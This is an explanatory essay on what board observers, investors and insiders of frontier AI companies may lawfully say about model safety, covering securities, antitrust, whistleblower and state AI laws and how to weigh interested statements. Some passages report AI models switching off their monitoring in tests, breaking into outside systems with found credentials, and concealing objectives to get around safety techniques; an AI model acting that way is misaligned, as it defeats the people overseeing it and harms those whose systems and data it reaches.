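Courts have considered whether observers share directors' responsibility for what a company tells the public. The main ruling is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Tibet Pharmaceuticals controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines and sold three million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale, mentioned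 a long-term loan but omitted that the Chinese business had defaulted on a government loan and that a judgment had given it 60 days to repay. The Chinese government then froze the business's assets, and Tibet did not disclose that either. Soon after the sale, a bank auctioned off the assets and the share price collapsed.

The buyers sued several people, including two non-voting board observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs. Zou was an early investor and the sole director of the subsidiary through which Tibet controlled the Chinese company. Downs worked at the investment bank that sold the shares and that chose both observers.

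The claim relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue a company's directors over a false or incomplete registration statement without proving that the directors intended to deceive. The section also covers anyone named in the statement as performing "similar functions" to a director. Tibet said in its registration statement that the observers could not vote but "may nevertheless significantly influence" the outcome of matters before the board. The trial judge thought a jury should decide whether this made their functions similar to a director's, because an influential observer might matter more than a director with a single vote.

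The appeals court disagreed, two to one. It found that the observers, unlike directors, could not vote, were loyal to the bank that had chosen them, and could not be removed by stockholders. It compared them to an investment analyst who has special access to a company's managers and may be very persuasive, but is not a director. Judge Cowen, who dissented, pointed out that Congress had written "similar" and could have chosen a narrower word. The majority based its decision only on how the registration statement described the two men, not on what they had actually done or known.

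Section 11 gives directors a strong reason to check a registration statement, because a director who is sued can defend the case by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it said. Observers don't need that defence. They can still be liable for fraud, as the Third Circuit stressed, but a fraud case generally requires proof that the person knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. An observer who believes what managers say without checking it is therefore fairly safe from liability.

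Suppose Anthropic's registration statement contained an important false claim about its safeguards. Its directors could be sued under section 11, which gave them a reason to question the claim before the company filed it. On the reasoning in *Obasi*, a board observer could accept the same claim unchecked and repeat it in interviews without any risk under section 11. The ruling does not bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Section 11 also covers only registration statements, so it gives directors no extra reason to be careful in interviews. An observer whose firm has billions at stake may still investigate thoroughly, but the listener would need some evidence of that.

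### Microsoft's seat and Apple's

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, heard about Altman's November 2023 dismissal only shortly before the public did. When he returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships, held it until July 2024.

Microsoft then gave up the seat. In a letter to OpenAI, it said that the new board had made good progress and it no longer needed an observer. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were looking at the partnership at the time. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk argued that Microsoft had left under suspicion from regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) noted that he had presented no concrete evidence of such suspicion. The timing makes Musk's explanation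 plausible, but Microsoft may have left because it no longer needed the seat.

In early July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple would also have an observer on OpenAI's board, after agreeing to build ChatGPT into its devices. The observer was to be Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, but Apple never took up the seat. OpenAI said it would have no board observers and would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, including Microsoft, Apple and the venture firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. OpenAI has observers again today, but Kolter and Christiano come from the foundation and do not represent an investor.

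After this change the public knew less about which investors had access to OpenAI. While Microsoft had its seat, anyone could find out who the observer was and which company she worked for, and could assume she heard at least part of what the directors heard, although OpenAI had announced the seat without publishing its terms. There is no public list of who attends the stakeholder meetings or what OpenAI shows them. The investors probably also learned less about how the board worked, because guests at a briefing hear what the company has prepared and don't get to watch a director press a manager on a weak answer, as an observer can.

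Some investors nevertheless kept special access. Musk claimed that OpenAI had forbidden investors in its October 2024 funding round to back rivals such as his own company, xAI. Altman denied this in a sworn declaration quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He said that certain investors were to receive confidential information "on an ongoing basis", and that OpenAI would end their access if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. The quoted passage does not name the investors or describe the information. The public learned of the arrangement because a competitor had sued. The condition gives these investors less reason to favour a rival when they speak about OpenAI.

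### Antitrust law and shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. The government does not have to prove that the overlap harmed competition. The law is meant to prevent competitors from coordinating their decisions or exchanging sensitive information through a person who sits on both boards.

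Section 8 does not mention observers. Gasaway and Winter say that many companies ask for an observer seat at a competitor specifically to avoid section 8. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission challenged that practice in Musk's lawsuit. They argued in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", for example when a company sends an observer into a competitor's meeting because the law would bar it from sending a director. The agencies also cited the Chinese technology company Tencent, which after an investigation had given up its right to appoint directors or observers at the games company Epic.

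The agencies took no position on whether Microsoft had broken the law, and a court does not have to accept their reading of it. Their position had support from both political parties. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to a separate argument based on the FTC Act but welcomed the filing. He became the FTC's chairman later that month, and Gasaway and Winter took his support as a sign that the agencies' position might outlast the change of government.

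Musk's complaint named Templeton and Hoffman, the Microsoft director who had sat on OpenAI's board. At a February 2025 hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about them (Fortune, 2025). A month later she dismissed the section 8 claim without deciding whether an observer counts as a director. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board more than a year and a half before Musk raised the claim, and Templeton had left four months before. Because Musk had not shown that either overlap was likely to resume, there was no present or threatened injury for the court to prevent, and he therefore lacked standing.

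Later stages of the case have not answered the question. In May 2026 a jury decided that Musk had brought his claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose too late. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that both sides then turned to a possible second phase on antitrust. The remaining claims concern an alleged monopoly and alleged pressure on investors. According to the Miami Herald (2026), the judge told the lawyers that "it's not clear to me they are actually good claims". Lawyers still treat observer seats as risky. *All A-Board?* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, includes them among the positions that a broad reading of section 8 would cover.

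This uncertainty discourages the investors with the most technical expertise from observing AI companies' boards, because they are often competitors. They can still learn about the companies in other ways. A week after the agencies filed their statement, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so its engineers may have known more about how OpenAI's models behaved than Templeton could have learned from board papers.

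### Attending meetings and knowing the results

Managers decide most of what goes into board papers. A director may have a legal right to see nearly everything in the company, but has to know that something exists before asking for it.

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had received no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that its members had learned about it from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

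Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had an interest in showing that he withheld information from the board. But OpenAI could easily have contradicted her about the ChatGPT release if she was wrong. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, criticised her for returning to the subject and cited the independent review of the dismissal, but he did not dispute her account of the release. OpenAI's managers may have innocently thought that the launch didn't need the board's attention, because the company had already released similar models and presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Even so, the directors did not know about a major release in advance because someone else had decided what to tell them.

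Suppose a company's testers find a serious fault in a model. To use invented figures, there is a 60 percent chance that managers report it to the board. If they do, there is a 70 percent chance that the company lets the board observer see the report, and if it does, an 80 percent chance that the observer reads it closely enough to understand the problem. The observer then has about a one in three chance of knowing about the fault. In about two out of three such cases, an observer could honestly say, "I heard of no serious problems."

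An observer's statement about safety is more informative if the observer specifies what they saw. A listener learns much more from "I read the full test report" than from "I attended the board meetings", and might learn still more from "I asked for the report and the company refused". Confidentiality may allow an observer to say only that they attended. In that case, listeners should not assume that the observer saw the test results.

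## What insiders may lawfully tell the public

Anyone who has seen an AI company's test results has to consider contract, securities and whistleblower law before discussing the results in public. These laws apply differently to employees, directors, observers and investors, as a hypothetical case shows.

Nora works for a venture capital fund that owns 1 percent of a frontier AI company, and she is an observer on the company's board. The company is chartered in Delaware, has offices in San Francisco, and goes public on the same dates as Anthropic. It submits a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June 2026 and files the statement publicly on 26 October, and its shares start trading on 19 November. At a board meeting on 15 September, the head of testing says that in 4 of 50 trials a new model switched off the software monitoring it. The company's website still tells customers that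 its monitoring is reliable.

| Nora's choice | In September, before the listing | In December, after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a journalist about the test | Breaks her contract | Normally still breaks it, although her seat has ended |
| Tell a regulator | Lawful if she reports a suspected violation in confidence | The same |
| Voice a general worry | Lawful if she reveals nothing confidential | The same |
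| Resign | Lawful, but she must keep the reason secret | Her seat has normally ended already |
| Sell shares | Probably illegal if the test result is important to investors | Illegal on the same condition, until the result is public |
| Stay silent | Lawful | Lawful |

### Telling a journalist

Nora signed a confidentiality promise like the one in the NVCA's template. If she describes the test to a reporter, she breaks that promise even if everything she says is true. The company can ask a court to order her to stop, and it can sue for its losses. Neither remedy helps much once the story is out. A court cannot recall a published article, and the company's own loss is hard to prove because a fall in the share price hurts the stockholders more directly than the company.

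The company is more likely to punish Nora commercially, by excluding her from meetings and her fund from the next funding round. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy that would hide a serious danger, but Nora would learn whether this applied to her promise only after the company sued her.

The company might also call the test results a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2018), stealing a trade secret is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but only if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically. A leak meant purely as a warning would probably not be a crime under this law. The company could still sue, because a civil suit doesn't require that intent. The newspaper runs much less risk than Nora, because American courts generally let the press publish true information of public concern that it obtained lawfully,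 even from a source who broke a promise.

A director would be in a similar position even without signing anything, because the duty of loyalty under Delaware law includes keeping the board's information confidential. A director appointed by a fund may usually share that information with the fund, but not with a newspaper. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation might have a better defence than most, since they could argue that a public warning served the foundation's mission. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

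Once the company is listed, the SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") also applies. It forbids the company and its senior officials from giving important unpublished facts to selected investors or analysts. If they do, the company must publish the facts at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, or promptly if it was accidental. The rule doesn't cover conversations with journalists, and it doesn't bind Nora, who doesn't speak for the company.

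Regulation FD does affect what investors can learn. In September, the company could tell only Nora's fund about the failed test. In December, it would have to tell everybody or first get the fund to promise to keep the news secret. So an investor in a listed AI company generally either knows only what the public knows or has promised not to repeat the rest.

### Telling a regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares, so a company doesn't break securities law just because its model fails a safety test. But the company may be committing fraud if it misleads buyers of its shares about the test, and this was true even before the listing. In 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos with deceiving its investors, although Theranos had never listed its shares. Nora could therefore report the company in September if she suspected that it was raising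 money by making a false claim about its monitoring.

Nora's promise of confidentiality would not prevent her from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities law violation. SEC Rule 21F-17, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede such contact, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for agreements about privileged legal information, so she could not rely on the rule to pass on the advice of the company's lawyers.

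For the first eight years of this rule, the SEC enforced it only on behalf of employees. *The SEC Clears the Path for Investors as Potential Whistleblowers* (Kustin, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) explains how that changed in 2019, when the SEC brought a claim against Collectors Café. The company had offered to buy back shares from investors who had complained, on the condition that they state that they had not asked any authority to investigate and would not do so. The SEC treated the clause itself as the violation, without alleging that it had stopped anyone from coming forward. A frontier AI company that put similar words into an agreement with its investors would risk a similar claim.

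The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers also applies to companies that aren't publicly listed. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower’s ability to communicate* describes a settled case against David Hansen, a co-founder of the privately held company NS8. The SEC alleged that after an employee raised a concern with him, Hansen took steps to limit the employee's access to the company's computer systems. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses that objection and cites a New York federal court that rejected it.

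A second exception protects Nora against trade secret claims. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives individuals immunity under every federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court papers filed under seal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it does not let Nora break other laws to get evidence, for instance by logging in to the company's test database without permission.

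Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. They do not have to mention it to observers, so Nora may never have heard of it. Both protections apply to individuals, so Nora can rely on them, but her fund, which is a party to the contract, is less clearly protected if it writes to the SEC in its own name.

Both exceptions depend on a suspected violation of law, and many of the dangers people fear from AI are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the letter in arguing for a federal law. If Nora's company had said nothing in public about its monitoring, she might have known the same alarming fact but had no violation to report.

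A report to the SEC also doesn't inform the public. Under eCFR's *Information obtained in investigations and examinations*, what the SEC learns in an investigation is non-public unless it enters the public record. The SEC may know about a failed test for years while the company's website continues to reassure customers. The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If Nora reported the company and later criticised it in public, her listeners should know that she could be paid if the SEC penalises it.

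### Voicing a general worry

Nora could instead say publicly that AI companies are releasing models faster than they can test them. This reveals nothing about the meeting, so her contract doesn't forbid it. But the public couldn't tell whether her worry came from something she heard in the boardroom or read in a newspaper.

People close to a company often say even less than this around a share offering, because securities law limits publicity. Before a company publicly files its registration statement, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Rule 135 lets the company announce a planned offering if it gives only a few basic facts. Anthropic (2026) did this on 1 June, giving no price or number of shares and stating that its notice was "not an offer to sell securities".

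From 26 October Anthropic could market its shares, but its written sales material had to meet the rules for a prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers. Lawyers usually advise a company to stay cautious for 25 days after trading starts, which for Anthropic means until 14 December. If a company breaks the publicity rules, the SEC can delay the offering and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

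These rules bind the company, its banks and others who take part in the sale. They normally don't cover an observer who speaks only for herself, though Nora would have to be more careful if her fund were selling shares in the offering. A warning that AI is dangerous is also unlikely to stir up demand for an AI company's shares, unless it makes a model sound impressive.

Anthropic's staff spoke quite freely. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down, more than three months after the draft filing. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend), put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. A shareholder who says the offering prevents them from discussing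 AI safety at all is therefore probably overstating what the law requires.

### Selling, resigning or staying silent

Nora's fund might prefer to sell before the news gets out. Insider trading law rests largely on SEC Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in the purchase or sale of any security, listed or not. Trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty is illegal, and Nora's promise of confidentiality is enough to create such a duty even though she is not a director. If she tells her colleagues about the test, the fund can't safely sell either, unless it committed to the sale before she learned of it.

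Whether the failed test is "material" depends on how important it would be to a reasonable investor. AI companies run thousands of tests, and models fail many of them. Four failures in 50 might take a week to fix, or they might delay the company's main product by six months, in which case the result is almost certainly material. If the fund then sells $100 million of shares and the price falls by 5 percent when the news comes out, the fund has avoided a $5 million loss. It could have to give up that sum and pay a civil penalty of up to three times as much, for a total of up to $20 million.

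Giving a tip can also be insider trading, but normally only if the person who gives it gains something. In 1983 the Supreme Court cleared Raymond Dirks, an analyst who heard about fraud at an insurance company from a former officer and told clients, who sold their shares. The officer wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally, so he had not breached his duty, and Dirks had not taken part in a breach. If Nora talked to a reporter purely to warn people, she would be breaking her contract but probably not insider trading law. That would change if her fund had bet on the share price falling.

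Nora may resign whenever she likes, but her promise will still bind her afterwards. Employees sometimes face harsher terms. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to promise that he would never criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Unlike Nora, a director of a listed AI company can put a disagreement over safety on the public record by resigning. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose this to the SEC within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it, which anyone can then read. The rule did not apply to Anthropic before its listing, and it doesn't apply to observers, so an observer who leaves over safety can only say that she has left.

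Staying silent is usually lawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, but that half-truths can. Nora is not responsible for misleading claims on the company's website merely because she knows they are misleading. But if something at a board meeting worried her and she tells a prospective buyer of shares, "I've sat in on every board meeting and heard nothing that worried me", she has lied in connection with a sale and could be liable for fraud. The law therefore makes it safer for an observer with bad news to say nothing than to offer specific reassurance. A vague compliment such as "they're serious people" is also safe, because courts seldom treat such words as statements of fact.

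### California's and New York's safety laws

Securities law protects people who buy shares. California and New York have also passed laws against false statements about AI safety. These laws apply even if no one trades shares because of the statements.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve dangerous conduct, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether it follows its own published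 safety framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The website in Nora's case could well break this law, since it describes how the company keeps its models under control. From 15 September, the company would struggle to claim good faith. But only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

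The ban applies to the developer, meaning the company that trained the model. Nora or her fund would not break SB 53 by repeating the false claim on television. An executive who speaks for the company can presumably cause it to break the law, but it is less clear whether a director who gives a personal opinion can. Investors who reassure the public about catastrophic risk therefore face less legal risk than the company, unless they mislead someone who is buying or selling shares.

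SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which include certain kinds of harm and loss of control. The company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Other employees are still protected by California's general labour law, but observers and investors have no comparable protection.

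SB 53 bans retaliation against the employees it covers and makes it easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. A board observer sees those reports only if they are included in the board papers she receives.

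Nora can still contact the state. California's attorney general runs a hotline that anyone can call to report possible violations of law, and keeps callers' identities confidential during the first review. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The failed test would not count as one, because SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

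New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar ban on false statements by frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

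The original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. New York removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so workers there must rely on more general laws. In September the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers "and others" with information to use a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Nora could use the portal, but the act would not protect her fund if the company worked out who had complained.

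| Protection | Employee | Director | Observer | Investment fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17: nobody may impede a report to the SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | The individuals who work there |
| Section 1833(b): immunity from trade secret claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | The individuals who work there |
| SB 53: no retaliation for safety reports | If safety risks are part of the job | Only if also such an employee | No | No |
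| RAISE Act: no retaliation for safety reports | No | No | No | No |

### Helen Toner's paper

A director can also criticise a company in public without revealing secrets. In October 2023, while she was still on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she worked. *Decoding Intentions* covers how outsiders can tell whether governments and companies mean what they say about AI. It suggests looking for costly signals, which are promises or actions that would be damaging for someone who did not mean them.

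The paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic. It described the document OpenAI published about GPT-4's risks as a costly signal of the company's interest in safety, but said the excitement about ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, had overshadowed it. Anthropic had given up an early lead by holding back its Claude model until another company released something similar. The paper interpreted this as a signal of restraint, and as a way to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off among OpenAI's competitors.

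The paper drew on public information, and Sam Altman objected to the harm it might do to OpenAI rather than to any breach of confidentiality. According to The New York Times, he told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He also wrote that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Altman was probably right that her position gave the criticism weight, since few readers would have noticed the same paragraphs from an author with no connection to OpenAI. But that does not make the criticism disloyal, because Toner owed her duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the company's image.

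The two sides disagree about whether Altman was then honest with the other directors. Toner said in her May 2024 interview that he had lied to them to get her removed, and that this damaged the board's trust in him when it was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. The New Yorker quoted a person familiar with Altman's view as saying that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove her but denied manipulating the board. Neither side gives the paper itself as the reason for his dismissal that November. Outsiders have not seen the conversations that would settle the disagreement.

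Toner left the board when Altman returned. Her case suggests that colleagues may penalize an insider for speaking even when the law does not. It also shows how much a careful insider can say. Anyone could check the paper's claims about the two companies' releases, so readers did not have to rely on Toner's access to OpenAI's boardroom or her impartiality.

### What Anthropic's prospectus says about danger

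Anthropic's prospectus contains some of the starkest warnings any company has given prospective shareholders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times had reported that wording a month before the public filing, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The section on risks takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, and calls the document unusually candid.

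Mowshowitz had the opposite impression. He found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He and Mills disagree partly because Mills compared the prospectus with other companies' filings, which contain nothing of the kind, while Mowshowitz compared it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere.

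Insiders have already spoken publicly about catastrophic risk. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined a national security adviser describing powerful AI as perhaps the most serious threat in a century. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Hubinger as saying before the offering, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He added that the risk from current models was low and that he feared later systems that improve themselves. These statements identify who holds the belief and, in some cases, how likely they think the disaster is. In the prospectus passages that Nolan and Mills quote, the company acknowledges that such concerns exist "within our organization" but gives no probability.

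Liability explains much of the difference. Leaving out an important risk exposes Anthropic and its directors to lawsuits under section 11, while almost nobody will complain if a listed risk never materialises. Its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, so the number of pages is poor evidence of how worried the company is. They have much less reason to say how likely each danger is, since "could pose" is safe whether Anthropic thinks the chance is 1 percent or 20. Federal law gives companies some protection when a forecast turns out wrong, but not when the forecast was made in an initial public offering.

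But liability does not explain all of it. Securities law would not have stopped Anthropic from printing Amodei's estimate as his sincere opinion. Anthropic also had customers and investors to reassure, and Mowshowitz thinks it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The same motive shows in what it told investors about the slowdown Amodei had called for in September. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes clear that it will not slow down alone, and states that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones.

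An essay isn't necessarily more honest than a prospectus. Amodei's essays also promote Anthropic, which lists his reputation among its business risks, and he faces little legal danger if a forecast in one of them is wrong. The SEC doesn't check that a prospectus is accurate, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its own, but section 11 makes it riskier to misstate past events in a prospectus than in an essay.

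Those facts are the most informative part of the document for a reader interested in safety. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

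In cases against Google's parent company in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, the federal appeals court for California held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Suppose Nora's company warns in the prospectus it files on 26 October that its models "may" one day interfere with monitoring, although the board has known since 15 September that one of them did. Nora still can't tell a newspaper, but she now has a much stronger case to take to the SEC.

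## How much an interested person's statement should change your mind

A listener can weigh what someone like Nora says about a model by estimating how likely she would have been to say the same thing if it were false. The listener does not need to settle whether she is honest.

### The same investor reassures and warns

A statement's likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. In an example with invented figures, a listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a new model is safe. An investor in the company then publicly says that it is. The listener estimates that this investor would say so 95 percent of the time if the model were safe, and 80 percent of the time if it were not.

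Of 1,000 such models, about 700 would be safe, and the investor would praise 665 of them. The other 300 would be unsafe, and the investor would praise 240 of those. Of the 905 praised models, 665 would be safe, so hearing the praise should raise a listener's confidence that a model is safe only from about 70 percent to about 73 percent. The likelihood ratio is the share of safe models praised (95 percent) divided by the share of unsafe models praised (80 percent), or about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the praise carried no information.

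Suppose an independent reviewer calls the model safe instead. The reviewer would say this 90 percent of the time if the model were safe and 20 percent of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The reviewer would therefore call 690 of the 1,000 models safe, and 630 of those would actually be safe, so the listener's confidence rises to about 91 percent.

The investor is slightly more likely than the reviewer to call a safe model safe. But the reviewer's statement that a model is safe is stronger evidence, because the reviewer seldom says this about an unsafe model.

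When several people judge independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so it would take nine such investors to move the listener as far as one reviewer. But if all nine heard the same company briefing, their judgments are not independent, and the other eight add very little evidence to the first investor's statement.

A warning from the same investor is much stronger evidence. If the investor always either praises or warns, they give warnings for 5 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. Among 1,000 models, that is 35 warnings about safe models and 60 about unsafe ones, so a warning raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 30 percent to about 63 percent. The likelihood ratio is 4, nearly as high as the reviewer's. Because the investor is reluctant to say anything bad, their praise is nearly worthless as evidence but their warning is valuable. However, they warn in only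 95 of 1,000 cases, so the listener usually hears praise.

The warning is a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker's interests if others believed it. It is much weaker evidence if the speaker gains from making a model sound powerful. *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What to Do About It* attributes much of the leading companies' talk of danger to that motive. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) also gives the more charitable view, that the executives may mean what they say, and notes that such talk could backfire if voters respond by demanding regulation. If the investor in the example gained from alarm, and so warned about 15 percent of safe models instead of 5 percent, the same warning would raise the chance of danger only to about 36 percent.

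Poor access can weaken a statement nearly as much as a conflict of interest. The board observer in an earlier example had about a one in three chance of learning of a serious fault. Suppose that observer owns no shares, is always honest, and says, "I heard of no serious problems." The observer would say this about every safe model and about two thirds of the unsafe ones, because they wouldn't have learned of the fault. The listener's confidence that the model is safe rises from 70 percent to 78 percent, which is not much higher than it was after the investor's praise.

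Nobody can look these percentages up. A record of how often a speaker praised something that later turned out to have a serious fault would help, but few AI investors have spoken about enough models to have one. A listener can try several figures instead. The praise raises the listener's confidence to 79 percent if the investor would praise an unsafe model 60 percent of the time, and to 71 percent if the investor would do so 90 percent of the time. Under either assumption, the listener would be wrong to feel sure that the model is safe.

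### What silence tells a listener

Economists first studied silence by looking at companies that choose what to tell investors. Suppose a company has given its model a safety score between 0 and 100. It can publish the score or withhold it but cannot lie about it, and everyone knows that the score exists. A company that scored 100 will publish. Listeners then know that a silent company scored less than 100, so a company that scored 99 does better by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to 98 and each score below it. Only a company that scored 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so listeners are right to assume that a silent company scored 0.

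Real companies withhold a lot of information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. In his model, outsiders cannot be sure that the manager has the information, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who knows nothing.

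The effect depends on how likely it is that the manager knows. In the safety score example, if all scores are equally likely and there is a 50 percent chance that the company has run the test, a company that has run it will publish any score above about 41 and withhold the rest. Silent companies then include those that haven't run the test, whose scores would average 50, and those hiding scores, which average about 21. Together they average about 41, so a company that scores 41 gains nothing by publishing. If the chance that the company has run the test is 90 percent, the cut-off falls to about 24, because silence looks worse when listeners are surer that the company has a score.

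A promise of confidentiality is another innocent explanation for a board observer's silence. In another invented example, 30 percent of models are unsafe, and an observer warns the public only when a model is unsafe and the observer is free to speak. An observer who is free to speak 20 percent of the time would warn about 60 of the 300 unsafe models in every 1,000 and stay silent about the other 240 and all 700 safe ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 30 percent to about 26 percent. If the observer is free to speak 90 percent of the time, silence lowers it to about 4 percent.

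Silence under a confidentiality agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The same is true of silence from an observer who could lawfully speak but fears losing a place in the next funding round. The 4 percent figure also assumes that the observer always knows when a model is unsafe. If the observer has only a one in three chance of knowing, and is free to speak 90 percent of the time, silence should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger only to 23 percent.

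The company's silence in Dye's model is bad news, because the company would have published a good score, but the observer's silence is mildly good news, because the observer would have spoken only to warn. A change of habit can be more informative than either silence. If an observer has told reporters every quarter that they have no concerns and then stops, the confidentiality agreement does not explain the change, because it was in force all along, but lawyers' advice before a share offering might.

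### Why costless talk turns vague

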